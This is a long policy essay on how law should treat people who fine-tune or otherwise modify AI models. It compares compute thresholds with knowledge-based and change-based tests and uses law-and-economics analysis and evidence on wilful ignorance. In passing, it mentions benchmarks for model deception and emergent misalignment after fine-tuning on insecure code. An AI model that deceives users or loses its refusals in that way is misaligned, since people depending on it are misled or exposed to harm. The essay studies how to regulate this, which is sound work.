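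Better tests are becoming available. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to help with weapons, because models with similar overall scores can misbehave in very different ways. For now, a modifier can use a basic test to detect that refusals have collapsed, but a good result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

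### The study that would settle the question

To find out whether size predicts risk, researchers would have to vary compute, amount of data and type of data separately, across many models, and measure safeguards and dangerous abilities each time. Pacchiardi and colleagues described much of this design in a protocol they proposed for the Joint Research Centre, but no one appears to have carried out such a study over the range that matters to a legislator.

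The closest studies each address part of this question. Cao and colleagues varied the model and the type of data but kept the amount of training nearly constant. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models and thirteen datasets, using one training configuration and one seed. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) evaluated more than 350 models and varied the language, the seed, the number of passes over the data and other training settings, but its largest models had about 4 billion weights. All three studies stayed far below the one-third threshold, so they can show that small modifications are sometimes dangerous but not how much more dangerous large ones are.

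The likely obstacle is cost. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, one run at the threshold takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That would cost about $420,000 on chips that perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rent for $2.50 an hour, and the study would need dozens of these runs. With a model of 1 billion weights trained on 9 trillion tokens, each run would cost about $31,000, which a government institute could afford. But emergent misalignment from training on insecure code appeared consistently only in the largest open models, so a study of small models could miss it.

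## Who should bear the cost of working out what the law covers?

Someone has to work out which modifications the law covers. The legislature does most of this work if it writes a rule, but leaves most of it to modifiers and courts if it writes a standard. Law and economics offers a way to compare the costs, although nobody has measured most of the figures required for AI.

### Kaplow's analysis

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains that a rule usually costs more to write than a standard, but a standard costs more each time someone has to interpret it before acting or apply it afterwards. The legislature pays the writing cost once, while the other costs recur, so rules have the advantage when the same question comes up often. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) describes courts that apply a standard to frequent, identical disputes as repeating the same work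 each time.

The choice between a rule and a standard also affects behaviour. If looking up a rule costs less than predicting how a court will apply a standard, more people will find out what the law requires and act on it.

Kaplow treats a law's complexity, meaning how finely it distinguishes between kinds of behaviour, as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. Both can be simple or complex. "More than a third of the original compute" is a simple rule. A schedule with different thresholds for distillation, reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning, each varying with the type of data, would be a complex rule. A law covering anyone who used "excessive" compute would be a simple standard, because a court would decide later how much was excessive but would still consider only compute.

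People often blame rules for errors that come from simplicity. For example, the one-third threshold misses a model trained on insecure code because it ignores what the training data contains, and the "excessive compute" standard would miss it for the same reason.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a rule for modifiers costs €10 million to write, mostly for research and consultation, and each modifier then spends €1,000 applying it. A standard costs only €1 million to write, but each modifier spends €20,000 on lawyers and tests to find out whether the law covers it. These figures are invented. With n modifiers, the two cost the same when

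10,000,000 + 1,000n = 1,000,000 + 20,000n

which gives n = 9,000,000 ÷ 19,000, or about 474. The standard is cheaper with fewer modifiers than that, and the rule is cheaper with more. With 10,000 modifiers, the rule costs €20 million in total and the standard €201 million. The public pays half the cost of the rule, while modifiers pay almost the whole cost of the standard.

€20,000 is a lot for a small firm to spend on finding out whether one law applies. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulation-related tasks. If the hospital firm's twenty employees each cost €60,000 a year, that share would be about €16,000 a year for all regulation, which is €4,000 less than the cost of checking this one law.

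The answer changes if the rule goes out of date and has to be rewritten. The table below covers ten years and assumes that each rewrite costs another €10 million and that the wording of the standard stays the same.

| How often the legislature rewrites the rule | Cost of writing the rule over ten years | Break-even number of decisions over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | €10 million | 474 | 47 |
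| Every two years | €50 million | 2,579 | 258 |
| Every year | €100 million | 5,211 | 521 |

Rewriting the guidelines every year makes the break-even point eleven times higher. But changing one number in them should cost much less than writing them. If each annual revision cost €1 million, the break-even point would be only about 95 decisions a year.

So far the example counts only the cost of finding out what the law covers, not the harm from wrong answers. With 10,000 modifiers, the rule saves €181 million, or €18,100 per modifier. Suppose that, for every 1,000 modifiers, the standard would prevent one accident that the rule allows. If the average accident did more than €18.1 million of damage, the standard would be the better choice. There are too few documented accidents to estimate the real figures.

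A standard can also look cheap because people don't find out what it requires. Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, points out that some people will inform themselves about a rule but not about a standard. If only 500 of the 10,000 modifiers paid for advice, the standard would cost €11 million, less than the rule, but the other 9,500 would act without knowing what the law required.

### How many modifiers there are

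Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public models in August 2026, up from 2.43 million at the start of the period covered by its mid-year analysis, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The platform took more than 1,000 days to reach its first million models and 335 days to add the second (AI World, 2025).

A large share of these are modifications of other models. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly* lists 20 organisations whose models have about 424,000 derivatives in total. Just over half are adapters, small add-ons trained while the original weights stay fixed. About two fifths are fine-tuned versions, and most of the rest are quantised copies.

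There are far fewer modifiers than modified models. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) counted 505,277 active language models and 90,351 contributors on the platform at the end of 2025, an average of between five and six models each. Some of these contributors are original developers. Of the 50 model producers who answered the survey, 64% publish between one and five models a year.

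Most contributors would never need legal advice about a law on AI developers, since 85.6% of the models on the platform have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. However, the platform's counts omit models that companies modify privately or through an API. If just one contributor in 100 had to decide once a year whether the law applied, they would make about 900 decisions a year in total, more than any break-even figure in the table.

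Posner doubts that legislators can use this kind of calculation. They would need to know the cost of writing and enforcing each law, the price of legal advice, and the likelihood of accidents among people who had and hadn't informed themselves. A legislature that learned all this through hearings and studies would probably know enough to write a good rule. It would also have to decide how much to spend on the studies, another calculation with the same problem. Posner observes that legislatures mostly copy earlier laws instead. The European Commission did something similar when it based its test for modified models on its general handbook for products.

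The objection is strongest when the two options cost about the same. But at 900 decisions a year, the standard would be cheaper over ten years only if the legislature rewrote the rule every year and each rewrite cost more than about €17 million. The invented drafting cost could therefore be considerably too low without changing the result.

### Who has the information

The example assumes that a modifier can apply the rule for €1,000. For the one-third threshold, the real cost could be close to zero if the modifier knows how much compute the original developer used, and much higher if it has to find out.

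Public records are often too incomplete or inaccurate to help. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong. Another study it cites found that only 14% of 159,000 models disclosed their training datasets. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 27.9% of producers trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Fortunately, most downloads are of models with short ancestries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% went to models that had gone through two or more rounds of modification.

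Original developers could supply the missing compute figures with much less total work than modifiers would need to find them. Hugging Face's table lists 134,553 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, made from only 271 base models. If Alibaba published the training compute of those 271 models, each disclosure would save about 500 searches on average. Requiring original developers to publish training compute would therefore make a relative compute threshold much easier for modifiers to apply. This duty would do little for a knowledge test or a change test, because the relevant facts arise only after the original developer has released the model.

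### Variety and change

Korobkin argues that standards have an advantage when cases vary widely, because a legislature would need many rules to cover the different combinations of facts. They also have an advantage when circumstances change. A rule about safety equipment may be right one year and wrong the next as technology gets cheaper, but a standard that requires all cost-justified precautions can stay the same.

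Laufer and colleagues found that a modified model did a different type of task from its parent in 23% of cases, such as classifying text instead of generating it, and had a different licence in 15%. But on average, two models with the same parent were more like each other than either was like the parent. This suggests that modifiers tend to make similar changes, which a legislature could describe in a manageable set of rules.

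But these similarities come from the models' descriptions, and the experiments with harmless training data showed that their behaviour may vary much more. A rule that sorted modifications by technique would not reflect such differences. A standard could account for them, but only if someone tested each model, and that testing is a large part of why standards are expensive.

Change is harder to assess. If a legislature had based a threshold on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning in early 2025, the threshold might have been obsolete a year later, when Cursor used far more compute relative to its base model. Rules that name particular models would become outdated even faster, because engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. But new techniques do not always require new rules. A relative threshold adjusts automatically as original models grow, and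 it needs rewriting only when the relationship between compute and risk changes.

Standards can also become more specific over time. Korobkin gives the example of a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. Once a court has held that an apartment without heating is uninhabitable, and later courts follow that decision, landlords have a rule about heating. If regulators also followed their earlier decisions about modifiers, the first cases would cost more than later ones. Suppose the first 200 modifiers in the example each spent €20,000, but later ones could rely on those decisions and spend only €5,000. The rule would then break even at 1,500 modifiers instead of 474.

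A regulator that chose a standard would need to publish its decisions and reasoning, with enough technical detail for other modifiers to compare their own models. A private assurance to one firm doesn't help other firms work out whether the law covers them.

Some standards are easy to follow from the start. Korobkin notes that a manufacturer may find it easier to do what others in its business do than to learn a complex rule. A law could similarly require modifiers to run the tests that careful modifiers normally run. But current practice is a weak basis for such a law. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of the model derived from it, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards labeled as automatically generated.

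### How modifiers respond to uncertainty

Kaplow's comparison starts from the cost of information, but Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that an uncertain standard can also lead people to take too much care or too little. People may do more than the law requires because extra care reduces the chance of an unfavourable decision, or less because they may escape punishment.

Suppose a law covers modifiers who should have known that their changes were dangerous, and a court decides afterwards whether a modifier tested its model adequately. The fine is €50,000, and the other figures are again invented:

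| Testing | Cost | Chance that the court finds it inadequate | Expected total if the regulator always checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 95% | €47,500 |
| Basic | €1,000 | 30% | €16,000 |
| Extensive | €10,000 | 2% | €11,000 |

A firm that is certain the regulator will check does best to pay for extensive testing, even if the public needs only basic testing. For a firm with less than about a 3% chance of being checked, the cheapest choice is no testing. A rule stating that the basic test is sufficient would stop the first firm from overspending. It would barely affect the second firm, because skipping the test would still be cheapest if the chance of a check were below 2%.

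The calculation assumes that firms know these probabilities and act on them. A large company with lawyers may come close to doing so, but most small modifiers probably don't know how likely a check is. Since a regulator can examine only a few of the tens of thousands of modifiers, most of them seem more likely to take too little care than too much. More frequent checks would do more to correct that than changing the form of the law.

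Korobkin does not assume that people always calculate rationally, and argues that biases in judgment may affect rules and standards differently. Self-serving bias may lead a modifier eager to release its model to decide that "reasonable" testing is whatever it has already done. Hindsight bias can make a danger seem more foreseeable to a judge who knows that someone was hurt. Both biases are more of a concern for a standard based on what the modifier should have known than for a rule based on how much compute it used.

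Uncertain standards have an advantage that Kaplow's framework omits, because they can help a regulator learn what precautions cost. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, analyse a regulator that must set one requirement for everybody without knowing each firm's costs. Suppose a safety programme is worth €50,000 to the public for each firm that adopts it. It costs €20,000 for firms that already have the right staff and €100,000 for the others. Requiring it of every firm is worthwhile only if the share of low-cost firms exceeds

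(100,000 − 50,000) ÷ (100,000 − 20,000) = 62.5%

A legislature writing a rule has to guess this share. With a standard, a regulator can first see what firms do in anticipation and then decide what to require. But firms that do too much at first waste money, and those that do too little have to make expensive corrections later. A large firm may also deliberately do too little so that the regulator will settle for a weaker requirement, though a small firm among many has no such influence.

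Kotowski and colleagues find a stronger case for a standard when firms are small, as most modifiers are, but their other assumptions fit small modifiers badly. They assume that the regulator can observe each firm's precautions and knows how much they benefit the public, that enforcement is perfect, and that the costs of gathering information have already been paid. A regulator may not even know that a modified model exists, and later corrections may be impossible if the modifier has published the weights and other people have downloaded them. The argument is more useful for the few companies that make very large modifications, since a regulator could watch them closely, but those companies might also be large enough to influence the standard.

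### Could AI do the work?

Much of the cost of a standard is skilled labour, and AI may reduce that cost. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. These systems could test models, attack them to find weaknesses, track changes in the law, translate legal requirements into company procedures, and file reports. Some leading developers already automate part of their adversarial testing.

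If AI reduced the work of determining what the law covers, standards would benefit more than rules because they require more of that work from each modifier. In the invented example, a 90% reduction would leave each modifier spending €2,000 under the standard and €100 under the rule, and would raise the break-even point from 474 modifiers to about 4,700. But AI could also make laws cheaper to write. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators could use it to draft and analyse many versions of a rule. If drafting costs also fell by 90%, the break-even point would return to 474.

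Regulators could also use AI to answer requests for guidance almost immediately. A modifier could then learn how a standard applied to its plans before it started training, which would give the standard one of the main advantages of a rule. The answer would have to bind the regulator, though, or the modifier would still be uncertain.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some AI laws include an "automatability trigger", which would delay the law until AI could do enough of the compliance work. Their sample clause concerns a law on exporting models that help untrained people engineer pathogens. The law would take effect only once a generally available tool could determine whether it covered a given model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each and a price of at most $10,000 per model.

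Such a tool would make a change test much easier to apply, but the sample figures would not suit most modifiers. The sample law covers only models trained with more than $10 million of compute, so $10,000 is a minor expense for their developers, but the hospital firm's training run would cost only about $2 in rented computing. The tool would also raise many false alarms if dangerous models were rare. If 100 of 100,000 modified models were dangerous, a tool with 1% error rates would find 99 of them and wrongly flag 999 harmless ones.

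O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge several limits. Some forms of testing require people, physical security requires work outside a computer, and AI cannot shorten a mandatory waiting period. Regulators would find it hard to measure how much money a tool saved and harder still to predict the savings for each firm. An automatability trigger could also delay a law too long if dangerous abilities appeared before the tool did. A malicious developer could use the tool's scores to train a more dangerous model.

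Some of the uncertainty in a standard also comes from disagreement about values. An AI system can estimate how often a modified model helps with harmful requests, but a legislature, regulator or court still has to decide what rate is unacceptable.

### Facts that would decide the matter

The number of modifiers favours a rule at least for the common, easy cases, such as the hospital firm's. A legislator could test that conclusion by collecting five figures:

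- **Modifiers with a real question.** The regulator could survey a sample of contributors and API customers to find out how many supply modified models commercially. If only a few dozen a year have any reason to think the law might cover them, a standard becomes affordable.
- **The cost of an answer.** Researchers could give the same 50 small firms a draft rule and a draft standard, record the hours each firm spends, and compare the answers with a regulator's. If firms reach the right answer under the standard almost as quickly, the main argument for a rule disappears.
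- **The life of a threshold.** Repeating the same fine-tuning experiments every year would show how quickly a given amount of compute comes to produce larger changes. Rapid movement would favour a standard, unless the regulator could revise the number cheaply.
- **The harm each test would miss.** Incident reports that identified the modified model, its original and the training used would let researchers check which accidents each test would have covered. A few very costly accidents below the compute threshold could outweigh all the savings from a rule.
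- **The chance of a check.** If the regulator can examine only one modifier in a thousand, many of the others may do nothing under either form of law, and spending on inspections may achieve more than better drafting.

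## Do people avoid learning what would bring them under the law?

Under a knowledge test, a company that tests its modified model may take on duties it would have avoided by not testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that specialists charge €20,000 to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the modification has a 10% chance of being risky. If testing shows that it is risky, complying with the resulting duties costs the company €500,000. If it is risky and the company never finds out, accidents and lost customers cost the company €300,000.

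| Law | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Duties follow only from knowledge | 20,000 + 10% × 500,000 = €70,000 | 10% × 300,000 = €30,000 |
| Duties apply regardless, with a 50% chance of a €1.5 million fine for a risky unregistered model | €70,000 | 10% × (300,000 + 750,000) = €105,000 |

The company saves €40,000 under the first law by staying ignorant, and €35,000 under the second by testing.

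Cheaper tests would not change the first result. Even a free test would leave the company with an expected cost of €50,000, against €30,000 for ignorance. In general, testing pays only if

T < p × (H + qF − C)

where T is the cost of the test, p the chance that the model is risky, H what an undetected risk costs the company, q the chance of a fine, F the size of the fine, and C the cost of compliance. If duties follow only from actual knowledge, an ignorant company faces no fine, so qF is zero. The right-hand side is then negative whenever compliance costs more than an undetected risk, and no test is cheap enough to be worth buying. Harm to other people doesn't enter the calculation unless the company has to pay for it.

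The second law works only if the regulator enforces it. With these figures, testing saves money only if the chance of a fine exceeds about 27%. If the chance were 1%, the fine would have to exceed €40 million.

The result also changes if the company can repair the model. Suppose it can restore the model's refusals for €10,000 and so avoid the duties. The expected cost of testing is then €21,000, which is less than the cost of not testing, even under a knowledge test.

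### Liability and disclosure

Under strict liability in accident law, whoever causes harm pays for it, regardless of how careful they were or what they knew. Shavell (1992) showed in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that this rule gives people the right incentive to investigate risks. If the risky model in the example did €2 million of damage and the company had to pay for all of it, staying ignorant would have an expected cost of €200,000, so the company would buy the test.

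A duty to disclose risks can discourage companies from looking for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, because it may not have tested. When disclosure is mandatory, a company must publish whatever it finds, so testing is worth less to it and fewer companies test.

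The table below illustrates this with invented profits for a product that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous:

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if a test shows the product is safe | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Profit if a test shows it is dangerous | €20,000 | €60,000, by staying silent |
| Average profit after testing | €80,000 | €100,000 |
| Profit without a test | €70,000 | €60,000 |
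| Value of the test to the company | €10,000 | €40,000 |

A company that can buy a test for €20,000 does so only if disclosing the result is voluntary. Customers then learn of more good results than they would under mandatory disclosure, but never of bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell show that either system can be better for society. Under strict liability the two are equally good, because customers are compensated for any harm and no longer need the information.

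Less testing is not always harmful. Shavell (1994), *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that people spend too much on acquiring information when they are free to stay silent about it, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. But that analysis concerns information about the value of the thing sold. A dangerous AI model can also hurt people who had no part in the sale, so too little testing seems a greater worry than too much.

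A mandatory disclosure rule would not discourage testing if the government could also dictate exactly what companies must find out. Existing rules dictate only some of it. For example, Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

These models show that a knowledge test gives modifiers a reason to avoid testing, but not how strong that reason is. If most modifiers would test anyway to find out whether their product works, a knowledge test might do little harm.

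### Experiments with hidden payoffs

Most of the laboratory evidence on deliberate ignorance uses a game from Kuang, Dana and Weber's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). A player chooses between option A, which pays the player $6, and option B, which pays $5. In half of the games, A gives an anonymous second person $1 and B gives them $5. In the other half, these two amounts are swapped. The player can click a button to find out which game it is, at no cost.

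When players knew that the selfish option would hurt the other person, 26% chose it. When they had to click to find out whether it would, 44% didn't click. This is hard to explain if people care only about how the money is divided, because the generous majority should have wanted to know.

Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain the result with a model in which people also care about what their choices reveal to themselves. A person's payoff is

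a(θW − c) − kI + μE(θ)

Here a is 1 if the person makes the generous choice and 0 otherwise, W is the benefit to others, θ is how much the person cares about others, and c is the cost of being generous. I is 1 if the person gets the information, which costs k. The last term is the person's estimate of their own generosity, multiplied by its importance to them, μ. Someone who is only moderately generous is better off staying ignorant, because once informed they may have to choose between paying c and feeling selfish. A fine that falls only on those who knew could similarly lead a company to avoid finding out.

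Grossman and van der Weele tested the model by changing when players could find out which of the two games they were playing. In one version, players could find out only after saying what they would do in each game. The share who stayed ignorant fell from 54% to 26%, although the information could no longer affect their decision. In another experiment, players had to pay €0.50 to remain ignorant, and 12% did so, or about four people out of 33. This suggests that some people will pay for ignorance, but the sample is too small to establish how many, with a 95% interval of 4% to 28%.

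Later studies have confirmed the basic finding. Vu and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in a meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), and found that 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters told them the consequences.

*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports ignorance rates from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies. It also lists null results from Norwegian samples, from decisions about donations and from games based on trust. Small changes in presentation can have a large effect. In one experiment, ignorance dropped sharply when players had to actively choose whether to look, and dropped further when the computer showed the information unless they declined it. A fine-tuning service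 could apply this by running a safety test on every customer's model unless the customer opts out.

### How much of the ignorance is strategic

A player may also fail to click because of laziness, confusion or inattention. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, designed a control to separate these reasons from strategic ones. Some players faced the usual choice. Others faced the same payoffs, but the player's share went to a third person. Those players had nothing to gain from option A, so they had no reason to protect their self-image by staying ignorant. Exley and Kessler attribute to image concerns only the amount by which ignorance was lower in this second group.

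Across four studies with 4,626 participants, at most 19% to 34% of the ignorance was strategic in this sense, and the rest would have happened anyway. This is probably the most useful laboratory result for a legislator, because it is a reason not to count every untested model as a case of deliberate ignorance. If many modifiers don't test because it never occurs to them, a reminder or an automatic test may achieve more than changing what triggers the law.

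People who avoid information may also already differ from those who seek it. Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberately Ignoring Unfairness*, ran a game in which 1,370 participants could accept or reject a share of some money, sometimes without knowing the total. When they could find out the total for free, 53% chose not to. Those participants rejected 6% of unfair offers, while those who looked rejected 39%. But the average across both groups was 21%, which did not differ significantly from the rate among participants whom the researchers had told the total. The choice seems to have separated people who were more likely to accept unfair offers anyway from those who were not, without changing the overall rejection rate. Modifiers who skip tests may similarly be the ones who would have ignored a bad result, in which case forcing them to test would not by itself make their models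 safer.

### Whether ignorance lowers punishment

Staying ignorant makes legal sense only if other people treat it more leniently than knowledge. In an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber, *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2013), a third person could punish a player after seeing the player's decision and its result. Players who had stayed ignorant and caused an unfair outcome were punished less than those who had caused it knowingly. But when the outcome was fair, ignorant players were punished more than informed ones. People seem to disapprove of staying ignorant, though less than they disapprove of knowingly doing harm.

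Similarly, Grossman and van der Weele found that recipients rated players who made a selfish choice in ignorance as more "social" than players who made the same choice knowingly. A legislator who wants to remove this advantage of ignorance has to override a common intuition, as the law of wilful blindness is meant to do.

Bright-line rules can also make people less curious. In *Norms as Obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2022), an authority told some participants in a dictator game with hidden payoffs what to do. Those participants followed the instruction, whatever it was, without looking for information that people without an instruction considered important. A firm that knows it is far below the one-third threshold may likewise stop asking whether its model is safe. This would not be strategic, since the firm gains nothing by it, but the model would still go untested.

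None of these experiments involved a company or a statute, and the stakes were usually a few dollars. Companies may be more strategic than students because they have lawyers who can work out when ignorance would benefit them, but they also employ engineers who want to know what their product does. The laboratory results make deliberate ignorance plausible among modifiers, but measuring the size of the effect requires cases in which a real legal duty depended on knowledge.

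### Chemicals in the United States and the EU

The best-documented case is the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, compares it with the EU's then-new REACH regulation. Under TSCA, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. According to GAO, the company must hand over any health and environmental test data it possesses or controls, but it does not have to generate any unless EPA writes a rule requiring it.

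In 2009 GAO found that 85% of these notices, of which EPA receives about 700 a year, contained no health or safety test data. The gap was even larger for the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2006 EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of them, according to GAO. It could require tests only if it showed that existing data were insufficient, and also either that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that production and exposure were substantial. Unless production and exposure were substantial, EPA therefore needed evidence of a possible risk before it could require testing.

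REACH instead bases the duty on quantity. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Across the Pond*, companies must register every chemical they place on the EU market in amounts above one metric ton. They must also supply information on its properties and effects, and sometimes run new tests to get it. By the last registration deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. Regulators have since found gaps in many of the files, but companies could not avoid the duty by having no data on a chemical.

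Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that American environmental law causes this kind of ignorance, because it does not require companies to study the harm they may be doing and often regulates them more when they study it. The TSCA record fits this argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Toxicity tests cost money and the law did not require them, so a company with no fear of regulation might have skipped them too. REACH shows that companies produce data when the law requires it, but not how many American companies would have tested if a bad result had carried no legal consequences.

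One voluntary programme counts somewhat against Wagner's explanation. EPA asked companies to provide basic test data on about 2,800 chemicals they made or imported in large amounts, and GAO reported that the industry had not agreed to provide it for just over 200 of them. If fear of the results had been the main obstacle, more companies would probably have refused. But some of the data already existed, and companies may have expected EPA to write compulsory rules if they didn't cooperate.

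TSCA also shows that avoiding knowledge and hiding it are different problems. The act requires a company to tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. In 1991 EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that searched their files for studies they should have reported earlier. Some had so many records to search that EPA (1991) let them request more time and urged them to send studies as they found them. Companies eventually submitted more than 10,000 documents.

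Those companies had done the research but not reported it, whether deliberately or because they judged the findings unimportant. Later, in 2005, DuPont paid a $10.25 million civil penalty to settle EPA's claims that it had withheld information about the chemical PFOA, some of it dating from 1981. Inspections and penalties can uncover existing studies, but not the results of tests that nobody ran. A law on model modifiers would need to deal with both withheld results and the failure to test.

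Congress amended TSCA in 2016, partly because of these problems. EPA can now order companies to test chemicals without a full rule-making, and it has to reach a decision on each new chemical's risk before a company can start making it. GAO's figures therefore apply to the older law, which was closer to a pure knowledge test.

### Patents

American patent law offers clearer evidence of motive. A court can award up to three times the ordinary damages if a company infringes a patent wilfully, which normally requires the company to have known of the patent. Some companies' lawyers have responded by telling engineers not to read patents. The Federal Trade Commission heard about this practice at its hearings on patent policy, and law professor Mark Lemley has described it in several articles.

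Here the link to the law is direct, because the lawyers who advise engineers not to read patents cite the threat of higher damages. There is no good estimate of how many engineers receive this advice and follow it. When Lisa Larrimore Ouellette surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers, 64% said they had read patents, so avoidance is far from universal. But many of her respondents worked at universities, where the threat of a patent suit is smaller. Other engineers may not read patents because they find them tedious and hard to understand.

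In 2003 the Commission recommended narrowing the test for wilful infringement to cases where the patent's owner had sent a written notice or the infringer had deliberately copied an invention it knew to be patented. Engineers could then read patents without increasing their company's legal exposure. The same reasoning supports basing the trigger for regulation on warnings from original developers, because modifiers would then have no reason to avoid reading general safety research.

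### House sales

Since 1996, anyone selling an American home built before 1978 has had to tell the buyer about any lead paint they know of and hand over any reports on it, but they don't have to test for it. Many states have similar rules about radon, a radioactive gas that can build up indoors and cause lung cancer. A seller who tests and finds nothing gains a small selling point, but one who finds a problem has to disclose it and will probably have to pay for repairs or accept a lower price.

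Home sellers who must disclose known radon have an obvious incentive not to test for it, and test kits are so cheap that price can hardly be the obstacle. But low testing rates among sellers would be weak evidence that they are avoiding the results, because many owners with no plans to sell have never tested either. A better study would compare sellers' testing rates in states that require disclosure of known radon with rates in states that don't, before and after each law took effect. It would also have to count tests whose results sellers kept to themselves.

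The federal lead rule partly avoids the problem by giving the buyer ten days to arrange an inspection. Buyers, unlike sellers, have an incentive to find out about lead paint before they commit. An AI law could similarly let a modifier's business customers, or the original developer, test a modified model before it goes on sale. That would help less when the danger is to the public. A hospital, for example, has little reason to check whether a model gives advice on nerve agents, though it has good reason to check for invented diagnoses.

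### HIV tests

More than half of American states have at some point made it a crime for people with HIV to expose others to the virus in certain circumstances. Many of these laws apply only to people who know they are infected, and critics have long warned that the laws give people a reason not to get tested.

The evidence suggests that the effect is small. In a 2014 study, Sun Goo Lee found that at-risk people in states with such laws were no less likely to report being tested than at-risk people elsewhere. However, reported testing was lower where newspapers wrote more about prosecutions. This correlation might have other causes, but it would make sense if people respond to a law only when they hear about it.

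Kesler and colleagues (2018) asked about motive directly in a survey at a Toronto clinic. Of 124 men who were HIV-negative or did not know their status, 9 (about 7%) said that concern about future prosecution made them less likely to get tested. The sample was small, and the survey recorded what the men said rather than what they did. It also included only men already using a clinic, so it would have missed any men who avoided clinics for fear of prosecution.

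The weak effect is roughly what the formula at the start of this section predicts. An undetected infection seriously harms the person who has it, because they miss early treatment that would protect their health, so H is large. A modifier whose model gives strangers advice on weapons may bear hardly any of the harm. The HIV studies therefore give legislators little reason to expect that modifiers will keep testing their models under a legal test based on knowledge. They suggest that modifiers are more likely to keep testing for faults that would hurt their own business.

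### Evidence on model modifiers

There is no direct measurement of how a knowledge test affects modifiers, because none has yet applied to them.

The available evidence describes what modifiers publish. In a 2024 study, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face and found that only about 15% had a completed evaluation section. The share of modified models with a published *safety* evaluation must be lower, since most evaluation sections report how well a model performs its task.

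This figure could mislead. A firm may test its model and not publish the results, particularly if they are bad, so the true rate of testing is higher than the published rate. The models on Hugging Face also include many experiments that hardly anyone uses, and a low rate among those is weak evidence about companies that sell modified models to hospitals or banks. The 15% covers both original and modified models.

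The figure does provide a baseline. Most people who published models were not reporting evaluations even when no law gave them this reason to stay ignorant. As in Exley and Kessler's experiments, much of the ignorance would probably exist anyway. If a legislature adopted a knowledge test and researchers then found that only 10% of modified models had a published safety evaluation, the researchers could not attribute the low rate to the law without knowing the rate before it.

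The closest evidence from technology companies concerns children's privacy. The main American law on the subject applies to general-audience services only if the operator has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. In September 2025, former researchers at Meta told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had discouraged research that could show young children using its virtual-reality headsets. Meta rejected the allegations. If the allegations are accurate, Meta avoided knowledge in the way that critics of knowledge tests fear, and it has far more legal advice than most modifiers do. But allegations about one firm can't show how common the practice is.

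### An experiment on modifiers

Researchers could measure the effect by giving modifiers the same test under different legal conditions. They might recruit people who fine-tune models professionally, pay each of them to prepare a model for release, and offer them a free safety test. A bad result would be followed by several hours of unpaid paperwork, standing in for a developer's duties. The researchers would assign each person at random to one of three groups:

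| Group | Who has to do the paperwork |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Those who took the test and got a bad result |
| Change | Everyone whose model is risky, if a later spot check finds it |
| Control | Nobody, and the result stays private |

The control group would show how many people skip the test anyway, and comparing it with the knowledge group would show how many more skip it because of the legal consequence. If 60% of the control group took the test, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. Hugging Face has some 90,000 contributors, so recruiting 1,200 should be possible, although professionals would be harder to find than hobbyists.

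The researchers should also test every model themselves afterwards. If the people who declined to test had mostly safe models, their ignorance would have done little harm. If they had the riskier ones, a legal test based on knowledge would be missing the cases it is meant to catch. Varying the chance of a spot check would show whether the change group tests more only when it expects enforcement. Letting some participants repair their models before the paperwork is due would show whether that option is enough to restore testing.

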